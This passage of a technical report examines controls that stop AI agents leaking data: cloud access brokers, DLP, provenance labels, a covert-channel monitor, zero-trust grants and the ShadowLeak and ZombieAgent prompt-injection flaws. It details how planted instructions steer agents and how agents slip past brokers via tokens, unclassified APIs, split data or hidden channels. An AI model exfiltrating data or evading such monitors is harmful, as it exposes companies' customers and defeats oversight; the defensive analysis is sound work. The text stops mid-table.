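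The research firm Gartner defined the term "cloud access security broker" (CASB) in 2012, when employees were signing up for cloud services without telling their IT departments. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, security teams wanted one place to see which services people used and apply the same rules to all of them. Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Cloud Access Security* distinguishes CASBs from secure web gateways, the proxies that filter employees' general web browsing, because gateways usually lacked controls for individual cloud services.

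Vendors have since combined the two. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Gartner introduced the term "secure access service edge" in 2019 for networking and security services that a provider runs in the cloud. The security part later became its own category, "security service edge". Cisco's *What Is a CASB?* lists the CASB, the web gateway and zero-trust access as components of one architecture. A company may therefore have bought only some of these functions, which affects which uploads its broker can block.

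### Inline and API modes

In inline mode, the broker sits between the user and the service, so it can block an upload before the file arrives. In API mode, the company gives the broker access to the company's account at a service, and the broker reads the files, logs and permissions there and acts on what it finds.

API mode is useful when an agent stores a customer list privately and publishes it later. According to Microsoft's *Control cloud apps with policies*, a file policy can search a company's cloud services for files that are shared with outside domains or contain data such as card numbers, and then take any action the service allows. Unlike a network filter, the policy can consider a file's sharing setting together with its content. But an outsider may download the list before the broker reacts.

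API mode also works only in accounts that the broker has permission to read. Netskope, which sells a CASB, says its GitHub connection doesn't scan binary files or repositories outside the customer's organisation. Netskope's *API Data Protection Policy Actions per Cloud App* says the broker can't quarantine a file that an outsider uploads to a shared Slack channel, because the file belongs to another organisation. In test upload 3, the list goes to a stranger's account, so the broker has to stop the upload inline.

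### One upload through an inline broker

Suppose the agent attempts test upload 3 on a laptop whose traffic passes through Netskope's broker. In Netskope's *Configuring Real-time Protection Policies*, as it stood in August 2026, a policy consists of a source, a destination, an activity, an optional data loss prevention (DLP) profile and an action. DLP means inspecting content for data that must not leave. The broker handles the upload like this:

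1. Software on the laptop sends the traffic to the broker, which terminates TLS.
2. The broker finds the domain in its catalogue and identifies the service as files.example.
3. A connector, which is a set of rules for interpreting requests to a particular service, classifies the request as an upload and works out which account will receive it.
4. The broker looks up the source, which is normally the employee who is logged in on the laptop.
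5. It finds the policy that fits the source, account and activity. If that policy has a DLP profile, the broker also inspects the file.
6. It takes the policy's action, in this case blocking the upload.

Netskope calls each account an app instance, and customers can tag instances as sanctioned or unsanctioned. For Amazon's cloud, Netskope uses account IDs to identify the destination. A company can therefore allow uploads to its own account and block uploads to any other, even at a service that doesn't support tenant restriction headers.

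This depends on step 3. In a browser session, the broker can often identify the account from the login. An agent that uses an API key may never log in, so the connector may not be able to identify the account. The company's test with a second account should therefore use a script and an API key, because the broker could block an upload from a browser but allow the same upload from a script.

The "alert" action records the upload but lets it through, while "quarantine" holds the file until somebody reviews it. A "user alert" shows a page with a Proceed button and may ask for a justification. This can make an employee stop and think, but an agent that operates a browser can press the button and write a plausible reason, so the company should use "block" or "quarantine" for agents.

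### Agents without a browser session

Microsoft's broker, Defender for Cloud Apps, can also inspect uploads inline, but it normally intercepts traffic through the sign-in process. When an employee signs in to a protected service, Microsoft's identity system redirects the browser to a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests meant for the service and relays them. Edge, Microsoft's own browser, applies the controls itself.

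Both arrangements are designed for somebody using a browser. Microsoft says its session controls work with interactive single sign-on, and it advises administrators to block native apps so people can't bypass the controls. According to Microsoft, as of May 2026, an access policy covered only browser sessions unless the administrator set its client filter to mobile and desktop apps.

An agent that operates the employee's browser goes through the same controls as the employee. As with Microsoft's tenant restrictions, an agent that already has a token can skip the sign-in, so nothing redirects it to the proxy. The company can have the service refuse such tokens, or route the agent's traffic through a forward proxy, which doesn't depend on the sign-in.

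A token can cause the same problem without any agent. In Microsoft's example, its chat program Teams can get a token for the file service SharePoint without asking the user to sign in again. If a company has put SharePoint under session control but not Teams, the broker may miss the resulting session. Microsoft recommends putting all related applications under session control together.

### Services missing from the catalogue

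A broker can recognise an activity reliably only if somebody has studied what the service's requests look like. Netskope writes specific connectors for major business applications. For less common ones, it uses a universal connector that applies general rules to detect uploads, downloads and a few other activities. Netskope calls this detection "best-effort". Sites outside the catalogue get a similar connector that recognises even fewer activities.

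This works reasonably well for employees, who mostly use popular services through web pages. But an agent can read the documentation for an obscure API and start using it within a minute. The API may accept a file as one field in a larger message, which general rules might not recognise as an upload.

If the broker fails to recognise an upload, a policy that blocks only the upload activity lets it through, whereas a default-deny policy blocks it until somebody corrects the connector.

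Customers can define missing applications themselves. Netskope provides a Chrome extension that records an application's traffic for this purpose. For an API with no web page, the customer would have to write the definition from the API's documentation or from its own proxy logs.

Some traffic never reaches the broker. Customers with a Netskope licence that doesn't include the web gateway can send the broker only traffic for known cloud applications. A new file-sharing site isn't one of them, so test upload 1 would bypass the broker unless a default-deny firewall blocked it.

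Brokers can also have trouble telling services apart. WeTransfer, a file-sending service, stores its files in Amazon S3. Netskope attributes these uploads to WeTransfer using the referrer field, where a browser records the page that led to the request. Scripts often omit this field, so the broker may record only an upload to S3. A rule that limits S3 uploads to the company's own accounts would still block the upload.

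Shared domains create another gap. Netskope advises customers who block Google Drive to allow googleapis.com, among other domains, so that the rule doesn't break other Google services. But scripts also reach Drive's API through googleapis.com, so this exception could permit an agent's uploads. Customers should limit the exception to the services they need, then use a script to check that Drive is still blocked.

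### Telling an agent from its user

When an agent uses an employee's login, the broker attributes the agent's uploads to the employee. The company then can't give the agent fewer permissions than the employee, and an investigator can't tell from the broker's log whether the agent or the employee sent a file.

Microsoft and Netskope both let customers write rules about the client software, including the browser type or the user agent string, a short description a program sends of itself. These rules can detect a tool that identifies itself accurately, but not an agent that operates the employee's own browser or a script written to send a false string.

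SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Netskope's product could detect "non-human traffic patterns". A program that makes hundreds of requests a minute should be easy to spot, but an agent that opens one page at a time and waits for its model to respond may look much like a person. Even a correct detection shows only that some program sent the traffic, and that program could be a backup tool rather than an agent.

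Giving each agent a separate account solves more of the problem, because the broker can then apply a policy to that account. This works only if the agent can't also use the employee's login. Agents on servers may have no login that the broker recognises, and Netskope lists such traffic under "unknown" users. Netskope recommends a policy for these users, although some customers have to ask its support staff to turn the feature on.

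Most of the evidence about brokers comes from the companies that sell them. Documentation from Microsoft and Netskope describes how their products should behave but doesn't report how often they recognise an agent's uploads. A company can measure this by having an agent upload harmless files through a browser, a script and a tool server, then comparing its own record of the uploads with the broker's.

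### Broker features for agents

Vendors have started to inspect agents' tool calls as well as ordinary web requests. Entra Diff's *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's August instructions for a firewall, then in preview, that inspects traffic between agents and remote tool servers. An administrator can allow a tool server but block one of its tools, such as allowing "search documents" but not "share document". The firewall needs TLS inspection, and administrators assign its policies to users and groups.

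Netskope's *Agentic Broker* describes a similar, separately licensed add-on. Netskope lists two attributes for the add-on's header rules, the session identifier and the protocol version, and neither identifies the calling agent. For companies that don't yet know which tool servers their employees use, Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs* explains how to search gateway logs for traffic that looks like MCP.

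Microsoft's firewall can't detect a tool server running on the same device as the agent, because traffic between them never crosses the network. A broker that receives all of the device's traffic can still block the tool server's uploads, which do cross the network, but each upload appears to it as an ordinary web request, without the tool call behind it.

Another approach is to check tool calls inside the agent's platform. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains how Defender examines tool calls before they run in agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. If Defender judges the prompt suspicious, it blocks the call and notifies the user. This can cover hosted agents whose traffic never reaches the company's network. But Defender looks for signs of an attack, so it may miss an agent that picks the wrong account by mistake.

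These products change quickly, and a change can turn off protection. Microsoft introduced the Copilot Studio check as a preview in September 2025. In July 2026 it moved many of its agent security features to a separate product, Agent 365. Miller (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, says the move increased costs. Microsoft warned that existing Agent 365 rules set to block would stop blocking on 1 July until administrators recreated them on a new settings page. A company that missed the notice and didn't test its rules regularly could have believed they still worked.

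### How DLP recognises a customer list

A broker's DLP filter can compare a file with several kinds of evidence. Microsoft's session policies support all four methods in this table.

| Method | What the filter looks for | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Text in a known form, such as a US Social Security number | Names and support notes, which have no fixed form | A nine-digit order number |
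| Fingerprint | A match with a value computed from a known document | New data, or a thorough rewrite | Standard wording that many documents share |
| Trained classifier | Resemblance to examples of a type of document | A document unlike the examples | Invented customer records for software testing |
| Sensitivity label | A marking attached to the file | An unlabelled copy | A harmless file that somebody labelled too strictly |

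Agents make some of these misses more likely because they routinely rewrite what they read. An agent might turn the customer list into a paragraph about the company's ten largest clients. The paragraph would have no label and probably wouldn't match a fingerprint, but it would still be useful to a competitor. A filter that examines each request separately can also miss data that an agent sends in pieces, as the *Silent Egress* experiment suggested.

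One of Microsoft's examples shows how a rule for employees can fail with an agent. The rule blocks the upload of a file that contains Social Security numbers unless the file has a "Confidential" label. Microsoft suggests adding a message that tells the user how to label the file. The message is meant to teach employees to label their files, and they may also reconsider the upload when they read it. An agent may apply the label and try again. For agents, the company should restrict where files with that label can go, and it shouldn't let agents change labels.

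As of February 2026, Microsoft's broker inspected the content of a file only if it was smaller than 30 megabytes and had fewer than a million characters. The forty-megabyte customer list exceeds the size limit. At 100 characters per customer, a plain text list would reach the character limit at 10,000 customers. An optional setting applies the policy's action to files the broker can't scan. With it on, the broker blocks the list, but it also blocks large harmless files.

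False alarms become harder to manage when agents do the uploading. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless upload in 1,000. An employee who uploads 20 files a day would trigger a false alarm about every 50 working days. An agent that uploads 20,000 files a day would trigger about 20 a day. If one upload in 100,000 is a real leak and the filter catches 90% of leaks, reviewers would see roughly 110 false alarms for each leak it caught. The reviewers would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them.

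Microsoft also lets administrators set a daily limit on alerts for each policy. A busy agent could use up the limit in the morning, so a leak that afternoon would raise no alert, although the broker would still apply any block. A separate policy for agents keeps their alerts from using up the employees' limit.

DLP alone can't solve the tenant problem, because test uploads 2 and 3 contain the same file. A filter that blocks customer data everywhere also blocks the legitimate upload. The rule has to check both the content and the account, for instance by allowing customer data only in the company's own storage.

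### Tracking where the data came from

Information-flow control restricts data based on where it came from rather than what it looks like. The system labels data when the agent reads it, and anything the agent produces from that data inherits the label. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information between tasks, explains that labels can cover confidentiality (who may receive the data) and integrity (how far the system should trust it).

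Suppose a label R lists the permitted readers of a piece of data. The customer list is for the sales and support teams, and a public web page is for everybody. If the agent writes a summary from both, only the readers permitted for both sources may receive it:

R(summary) = R(list) ∩ R(page) = {sales, support}

The system refuses to send the summary to an outside newsletter service because the service isn't in that set, whether or not the summary contains a recognisable name or number. The summary also inherits the web page's low integrity, so a policy can stop it from determining where a file goes.

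Two systems from 2025 apply this idea to agents. FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, uses confidentiality and integrity labels. According to *SPA*, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and applies a policy to each tool. A policy might require the account receiving an upload to come from a trusted source. That would block test upload 3 if the stranger's account came from planted text, even if the domain was on the allowlist.

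These checks don't depend on the model's judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) examines an earlier defence that gave the model a carefully specified procedure for protecting private data but left it to decide whether each condition applied. An attacker could still mislead the model about the conditions. The paper's own design uses fixed code to classify the destination, track sensitive data and check each release.

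The main objection is that labels spread too far. A model can combine anything in its context, so a cautious system has to assume that every output depends on everything the agent has read. After the agent opens one untrusted page, the system may refuse unrelated actions. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit this by having a temporary branch of the agent read the untrusted material. The branch can return only an answer in a restricted form, and the system then discards the branch. For example, the branch could read a supplier's web page and return a delivery date, without passing any instructions on the page to the main agent.

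Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 benchmark runs with their defence, which kept between 64.2% and 91% utility, a measure of how much useful work the agent still did. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that attacks of this kind succeed less than about 0.23% of the time. New attacks designed against this defence might succeed more often. The lower utility figure is also a considerable drawback for a company that wants its agents to finish their work.

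Labels also have to stay attached to the data through every tool the agent uses. If a shell command copies the customer list into a new file and the system doesn't track the copy, a later upload of that file will look unrestricted. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes enforcing data-flow policies in the underlying data systems, such as databases, so that administrators don't depend on each agent's developer. This could cover many agents at once, but the customer list is still exposed once it leaves the systems that enforce the policy, so the company also needs an enforcement point on the network.

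### A monitor for hidden data

An agent under an attacker's influence might also hide data inside a harmless-looking message to an approved destination. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) argues that allowlists and DLP both miss such messages. He also doubts that labels can follow data through a language model. Systems that label the model's whole context avoid this difficulty but block more traffic.

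Metere's monitor tries to remove the places where data could be hidden, whether or not it has detected hidden data. It rewrites outgoing text into a standard form, limits how much suspicious content can go to each destination, and can release messages at fixed intervals. It also alters images and audio unless a trusted program has signed them.

To test the monitor, Metere built 15 encoders, programs that hide random bits in text, images, audio or the timing of messages, along with matching programs to recover them. If X is a hidden bit and Y is the bit that the receiver recovers, the remaining capacity is their mutual information:

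I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

With random bits, the result is 1 if the receiver always recovers the hidden bit, and 0 if the output reveals nothing about it. Metere reports the reduction as 1 − I(X;Y), after correcting for small samples.

When every stage enforced its rules, the monitor reduced the capacity of all the text and timing channels to zero, in 20 trials per channel. In its default mode, it reduced capacity by an average of only 60.2%. Of the nine text channels with default results, five fell to zero and four kept their full capacity, although the monitor flagged every attempt. The exact average is uncertain because these nine results average 55.6%, and Metere says the 60.2% figure covers eleven channels but lists only ten.

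Across all the media he tested, the monitor cut the amount of data that 14 of the 15 encoders could hide to zero. It could only limit the last one, to three bits per image by default. At that rate, an agent would need 43 images to leak a 128-bit key, so a company that can't accept the risk should also limit how many unsigned images an agent may send, or block them.

Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the monitor, and he wrote both the attacks and the defence. In his tests the monitor defeated those encoders, but a new one might hide data somewhere its rules don't reach. He invites others to add encoders to the benchmark. He also points out that no monitor can stop every leak, because an agent can always signal one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

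Metere acknowledges that aggressive blocking would alter or stop some legitimate traffic, such as long pieces of code, formatted tables and data files. He describes the default mode as a way to avoid false alarms at installation. His tests don't include a sample of ordinary business traffic, so they don't measure how often the monitor would damage legitimate traffic. A company could run the stricter stages in audit mode on its own traffic before turning them on.

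### The five test uploads

In this test, the inline broker receives and decrypts all traffic from the agent's machine. Its policy permits uploads to the company's account at files.example and blocks uploads elsewhere, including requests it can't classify. The API-mode broker can read only the company's own cloud accounts.

| Test upload | Inline broker | API-mode broker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unapproved file-sharing site | Blocks it | Can't see it |
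| 2. Company's account at the approved service | Allows it, unless a DLP rule flags the file or can't scan it | Allows it, and can check later whether the file has become public |
| 3. Stranger's account at the same service | Blocks it if the connector can identify the account | Can't see the stranger's account |
| 4. Unapproved API, through a tool server outside the sandbox | Blocks it if the tool server's traffic also goes through the broker | Can't see it |
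| 5. Hosted agent | Has no effect | Can't stop the upload, but may find a record of the agent reading the file |

For upload 3, the policy should also block requests whose account the connector can't identify. This may stop some of the company's own scripts if they use API keys, so administrators must either write a more precise connector or move those scripts to a login the broker recognises.

In upload 5, the record comes from the company's mailbox or document store, where the hosted agent read the customer list. If the broker detects an unusual number of reads, an administrator can withdraw the agent's access before it collects more files. The list the agent has already read is on the vendor's computers, where neither mode can act on it.

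## Zero-trust access brokers: deciding by identity

An agent can't upload a file it has never been able to read. Proxies and CASBs mostly act on the upload, while a zero-trust network access (ZTNA) broker acts earlier, when the agent tries to connect to the application that holds the file. The broker decides mainly by identity, meaning who or what is trying to connect.

### What zero trust means

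Older company networks tended to trust whatever was inside them, so an attacker who got in could move from one server to the next. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" for an approach in which a place on the company's network gives a program no special standing. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, set out NIST's version, which has three main components:

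- The policy engine decides whether a subject, which can be a person or a program, may use a resource.
- The policy administrator carries out the decision. It creates any credential the session needs and orders the connection opened or closed.
- The policy enforcement point opens the connection, monitors it and eventually ends it.

The engine decides on access separately for each session, and permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another. But NIST's design allows a check made "sometime recently", so the engine may not repeat the check before every request. An agent can make hundreds of requests in a few minutes, so its sessions should be short.

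The engine can also use a subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If that number suddenly passes 100, the engine can raise an alert, even though the employee is allowed to open each record. This is harder with agents, because one that checks the annual payroll might legitimately open 5,000 records in ten minutes. The engine needs a separate history for each agent, and preferably for each kind of task.

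### One connection through a ZTNA broker

Suppose an agent on an employee's laptop needs to reach the company's finance server. In the NIST design that most resembles a commercial ZTNA product, the laptop has client software, and the server sits behind a gateway and communicates only with that gateway.

1. The client software intercepts the agent's request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
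2. The engine checks the identity behind the request. On a laptop this is usually the employee's login.
3. It checks the context, such as the laptop's software version, its location and the time of day.
4. If the rules permit the connection, the administrator gives the client and the gateway what they need to connect, such as an address, a port and a session key.
5. The client and the gateway open an encrypted connection, and the agent can use the finance server.
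6. The administrator ends the connection when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out or the client fails a new identity check.

The agent still can't reach the personnel database or the build server, and may not be able to discover that they exist. A traditional virtual private network (VPN), by contrast, often connects a laptop to a large part of the company's network.

Not every company can be this precise. Older applications may have to share a gateway, and a subject that gets through it may see resources it has no permission to use. A web portal requires no client software, but it gives the engine less information about the machine.

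The gateway also allows or denies access to the application as a whole. Once the connection is open, the finance server's own permissions normally determine which files the agent can read. If the agent has the employee's permissions, it can read every finance file the employee can.

### ZTNA doesn't block uploads to the public internet

A ZTNA broker refuses unapproved connections only to the applications it protects, which are mostly private. A public file-sharing site isn't behind the company's gateway, so the agent can connect to it without going through the broker.

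In one of NIST's examples, Rose and colleagues describe a company with a conference centre where visitors can use the internet but can't reach or even detect the company's internal services. The design protects those services as intended, but it doesn't restrict what visitors upload or where they send it.

Microsoft sells the two functions as separate products, although customers can now buy them together. It presents Entra Private Access as a replacement for VPNs, while Entra Internet Access filters web traffic. According to a June 2026 copy of its documentation, Microsoft licenses its network controls for agents as part of Internet Access, so a company with only Private Access would not have them.

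To stop test upload 1, a company has to pair its ZTNA broker with a web gateway or a default-deny firewall. The firewall should also cover the private applications. If the broker lets an agent use a build server that can reach the whole internet, the agent may be able to send a file out from that server.

### Whose identity the broker checks

An agent that uses an employee's session looks like the employee to a ZTNA broker, as it does to a CASB. Multifactor authentication doesn't help much, because the employee may approve the login in the morning and the agent may then use the session all day.

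Suppose twelve agents share a service account called `reports`, and the log shows that `reports` opened the customer list. The company can tell that one of the agents opened it, but not which one, and it can't withdraw that agent's access without cutting off the other eleven.

Device checks reveal little about an agent in the cloud. A container that started a minute ago from a clean image will have current software and no malware, but the agent inside may still have just read a page with planted instructions. Time of day is also less informative, since agents routinely request accounts at three in the morning, when a request from an accountant would be odd. It would be more useful to check which image the container runs, which system started it and for what task.

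On a laptop, a company can separate the agent from its user by adapting another of NIST's designs, in which approved applications run in sandboxes and the enforcement point refuses requests from other programs on the same machine. Rose and colleagues intended the design to protect trusted applications from a compromised computer. A company could instead put the agent in the sandbox and give it its own identity and fewer permissions than the employee has.

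### Three ways to identify an agent

A delegated token is a credential that lets one party act for another. Under OAuth, the common standard for granting programs access to accounts, an agent's platform can exchange the employee's token for a shorter-lived one with narrower permissions. OAuth's token exchange standard calls this delegation when the new token names both the employee and the agent. If the token names only the employee, the standard calls it impersonation, and the broker can't tell from the token whether the employee or the agent is acting.

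A workload identity belongs to a running program. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, gives each program a name that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/finance/report-agent`. A local service checks facts about the program, such as which container it runs in, and issues a short-lived certificate or token with that name. The program therefore needs no stored password that it could leak. Stored passwords are also a risk in ordinary software, and in one preview feature Microsoft replaced a username and password with short-lived tokens for the connection between its identity service and SAP's personnel software.

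A registered agent identity is an entry in the company's directory for one agent, with an owner and permissions of its own. The company can write rules for it, review it and delete it.

| Type | What it establishes | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated token | Whose authority the agent is using | Which agent is using it, if the token names only the employee |
| Workload identity | Which program is running, and where | Which employee and task it is working for |
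| Registered agent identity | Which agent it is, and who is responsible for it | Whether the program that presents the identity is really that agent |

A company can use all of them together. The workload identity proves that the program is the registered report agent, and the program then receives a delegated token that names the agent and the employee. These identity checks limit the task only if the token's permissions do.

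### Microsoft's and Cloudflare's products

Microsoft's registry is Entra Agent ID. In January, Farooque (2026) explained in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* that companies could apply policies to these identities that grant or block access based on identity, risk and context. By May, Microsoft had published instructions for connecting agents built on other platforms, such as AWS Bedrock and n8n (*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, 2026). These agents can connect through a helper program that runs beside the agent or through federation, in which one identity system accepts another's credentials.

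This covers access to the company's resources. For internet traffic, Microsoft's Global Secure Access can filter what agents built in Copilot Studio send. The table is based on Microsoft's instructions as of May 2026 and its overview from June.

| Traffic from a Copilot Studio agent | Do the network policies apply? |
|---|---|
| Direct HTTP requests | Yes |
| Custom connectors | Yes, but an administrator must edit and save any that existed before the feature was turned on |
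| The connector for MCP tool servers | Yes |
| Other connectors | Only some |
| Bing search, including public websites used as knowledge | No |
| Knowledge stored in Dataverse or Azure SQL, Microsoft's databases | No |
| Computer Use, agent flows, prompt tools and child agents | No |
| Requests to the language model | No |

The omission of Computer Use from these policies is serious. Computer Use lets an agent operate a computer through its screen, so the agent can upload a file through almost any website. A company that relied on these policies would have had to turn Computer Use off for agents that read sensitive files.

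The policies also applied to every agent in the company's tenant, so if one agent needed a supplier's website, the rules had to permit that website for all of them. Microsoft could therefore use an agent's identity to decide what it read, but not yet to decide where a Copilot Studio agent sent data. It was also unclear how finished the feature was, because Microsoft's *Configure Global Secure Access, the Secure Web and AI Gateway for agents* still called it a preview in June, while the Entra instructions didn't.

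Microsoft also offers a feature, also in preview, that finds agents on employees' computers from their network traffic if the computer has the Global Secure Access client. Collab365's *Microsoft adds network controls for Copilot Studio agents* reports that the network controls extend to some of these agents, including OpenClaw. Microsoft's instructions described the controls only for Copilot Studio, so a company would do well to test whether they work for other agents.

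Cloudflare Access, a competing ZTNA service, takes a simpler approach. As of 2025, an administrator could create a service token, made up of an identifier and a secret, that let a program use a protected application without a person logging in. Access checks every request to a protected application, whether or not it comes from an agent. But it treats every program that presents the same token as the same client, so each agent needs its own. In 2025 Cloudflare also introduced portals that put several tool servers behind one login, but they have no effect when an agent reaches a tool server by another route.

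### One finance report for one hour

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the third-quarter finance report, a job that should take less than an hour. The employee can read 18,000 finance files and the customer list. Somebody has pasted a supplier's email into the report, and the email contains planted instructions to fetch the customer list and upload it.

If the agent has the employee's access, the document store receives a valid request from someone entitled to read the customer list, and returns the list. After that, only a control on the upload can prevent the leak.

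The company could instead give the agent a grant limited by task and time. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a feature of this kind, Dynamic Permissions. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* illustrates it with an agent that analyses accounting documents. The agent starts with no standing permissions and receives only what the work requires, never more than its user has. As a rule about sets of permissions:

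P(agent) = P(user) ∩ P(task) ∩ P(company policy)

The agent gets only permissions that appear in all three sets. For the finance report, the exchange could go like this:

1. The employee picks the report and asks for a summary.
2. A service outside the agent issues a token that names the agent and the employee. The token permits reading that report and saving one file in the employee's folder, from 10:00 to 11:00.
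3. The agent reads the report, including the planted text, and requests the customer list.
4. The document store refuses, because the list isn't in the grant, and logs the agent's name.
5. The agent saves its summary, and the token expires at 11:00.

The refusal in step 4 is also a useful warning, because an agent that summarises a report has no reason to request the customer list. The same request under the employee's login would look normal.

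Limiting the agent's access to its task protects files more here than limiting how long the access lasts. At two files a second, an agent with the employee's full access for one hour could copy 7,200 files. If it copies the customer list at 10:05, it can still upload the copy after its access ends. The time limit mainly helps with stolen tokens and forgotten permissions. Companies need help with forgotten permissions. Gerke reported in November, in *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, that Microsoft's tool for automatically managing agent identities, including removing old ones, would at first be available only as a public preview.

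The service that issues the grant has to base it on the employee's request, because planted text can influence anything the agent asks for. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) notes that Microsoft's design can require verified human approval for higher-impact actions. Reading a customer list should count as a higher-impact action, even though it changes no data.

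Narrow grants take work because somebody has to predict which files a task needs. An agent writing a summary that refers to last year's figures, for example, may also need last year's report. If agents stop too often to ask for access, administrators may permit whole folders. The easiest tasks to start with are those in which the employee picks the files.

### A correct identity and planted instructions

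Identity checks can't detect that an agent is following planted instructions, because it still has the right identity, the right owner and a valid token. Help Net Security notes that even an agent with appropriate access may attempt something outside its task.

The best reply is that a narrow grant limits the loss whatever the agent has been told to do, even if nobody detects the attack. In the example, the planted text could still make the agent leak the finance report, but not the customer list or the other 17,999 finance files.

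An agent with access to only the finance report could still leak what may be the company's most sensitive file. Some agents also need broad access. One that removes duplicates from the customer list has to read the whole list, so even its narrowest possible grant includes all of it. An agent can also leak more if it remembers earlier tasks. If it summarises 30 reports in a month and keeps its notes, it could leak material from all 30, although it never had permission to read more than one at a time. Starting each task with a fresh agent and no stored notes limits the possible leak to one report.

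Microsoft also tries to detect agents that drift from their task. Its Dynamic Agent Risk combines signals from the agent's identity, data, network and actions, and a rising risk can trigger restrictions. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes the agent's permission to approve expenses but still lets it review them.

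That response works better against fraud than against leaks. An agent that can no longer approve expenses can't pay an attacker, but it can still read every claim and perhaps send the details out. To prevent leaks, the system should first cut the agent's outside connections, which Microsoft lists among the possible restrictions. It also has to act before the upload finishes, and the announcement included no figures for how quickly or reliably the system detects drift.

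### The five test uploads

The result depends on whether the agent is allowed to read the customer list. The first column shows the results if it is, and the second shows the results if its grant covers only the finance report. The company has no web gateway or default-deny egress in either case.

| Test upload | Agent may read the list | Grant covers only the finance report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unapproved file-sharing site | Has no effect | Prevents it, because the agent has no list to send |
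| 2. Company's account at the approved service | Allows it | Prevents it, although the work is legitimate |
| 3. Stranger's account at the same service | Has no effect | Prevents it |
| 4. Unapproved API, through a tool server outside the sandbox | Has no effect | Prevents it, unless the tool server can read the list itself |
| 5. Hosted agent | Has no effect | Prevents it, if the document store applies the grant to the vendor's connection |

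Uploads 2 and 3 require the same read permission, so no read grant can allow one and block the other. A company whose agent has to upload the customer list needs a control that checks the receiving account, such as a tenant restriction.

In upload 4, the tool server may have its own login to the document store, with broader permissions than the agent. The agent can then get the list through the tool server, even though the store would have refused the agent's direct request. The tool server can fix this by passing on a delegated token that names the agent and the employee, so that the store applies the agent's grant instead of the tool server's.

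Upload 5 often begins with an employee who connects a hosted agent to a mailbox or document store and accepts every permission on the consent screen. The company can require an administrator to approve such connections and limit each one to a folder that doesn't contain the customer list.

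## Agents and tools whose traffic the company never sees

A resolver, proxy or inline broker can act only on traffic that reaches it, and some agent uploads bypass all three. A hosted agent sends files from its vendor's computers. A connector, a standing link between an agent's platform and another cloud service, can copy data from one service to another. A tool server or internal service can make the request for the agent, often under looser network rules than the agent's.

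### ShadowLeak

Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, on 18 September. Deep Research searches the web and the accounts a user has connected, then writes a report. Paganini (2025) explains in *ShadowLeak* that the flaw could expose sensitive data from a user's inbox when the agent had access to both Gmail and web browsing. Text planted in an email could trigger the leak even if the user never opened the email.

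In earlier research on such leaks, the user's own software sent the outgoing request, so a company's proxy could have blocked it. With ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers both collected the mail from Google's servers and sent the data out, so the company's resolver received no query, its proxy received no connection, and its inline CASB had no upload to classify.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August, about seven weeks later, according to OODA Loop, and notified Radware on 3 September. Customers couldn't have patched the flaw themselves, and they could have disconnected their mailboxes to protect themselves only if they had known about it.

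Radware then found another set of flaws, which it called ZombieAgent. Infosecurity Magazine reported in January 2026 that these could expose data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Radware had reported the flaws in September 2025, the month it published ShadowLeak, and OpenAI fixed them in mid-December. In its announcement, reproduced in KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*, Radware stressed that firewalls, web gateways and software on employees' computers would raise no alert.

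Researchers at Radware, which sells network security products, demonstrated both leaks, so these cases don't show that criminals ever used the flaws. Radware says ShadowLeak left no evidence at the network level, but the mail service may still have logged the agent's reads.

### Connectors and old permissions

A connector relies on permission that somebody gave earlier, perhaps for a different task.

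1. An employee links the company's document store to the agent's platform and accepts the permissions on the consent screen.
2. The document store issues a token, which the platform keeps on its own servers.
3. Weeks later, the employee asks the agent for a summary, and the platform uses the token to read the files.
4. The agent saves the result through a second connector, for example to an outside project-planning service.

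The company's network carries only the employee's conversation with the agent. Both services receive valid tokens, so neither has an obvious reason to refuse.

An administrator who reviews connectors one at a time can miss the risk, because this kind of leak needs one connector to read the data and another to send it out. If six connectors can read company data and four others can write to outside services, approving all ten creates 24 pairs that could leak data. Removing write permission from one of the four eliminates six of those pairs.

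The most useful question about a write permission is who can see the result. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, as it stood in December 2026, advises administrators to avoid write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. A comment in a private project might meet that condition, but a comment on a public issue wouldn't. OpenAI considers read actions in trusted apps less risky, though they can still supply the data for a leak. It advises against read actions in untrusted apps too, presumably because even a search query can carry data to the app's operator.

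Some platforms ask the user before a connector writes anything. As of November 2026, employees using Cowork on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans had to approve write tools for each task, unless an owner changed the setting. Anthropic exempts only the tools that a connector labels as read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so employees also have to approve harmless reads. This default is cautious, but employees who see so many prompts may stop reading them.

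### Tool servers outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox and the firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent restrict shell commands but not tool servers. The table uses Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026 and GitHub's from August.

| | Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Copilot's firewall |
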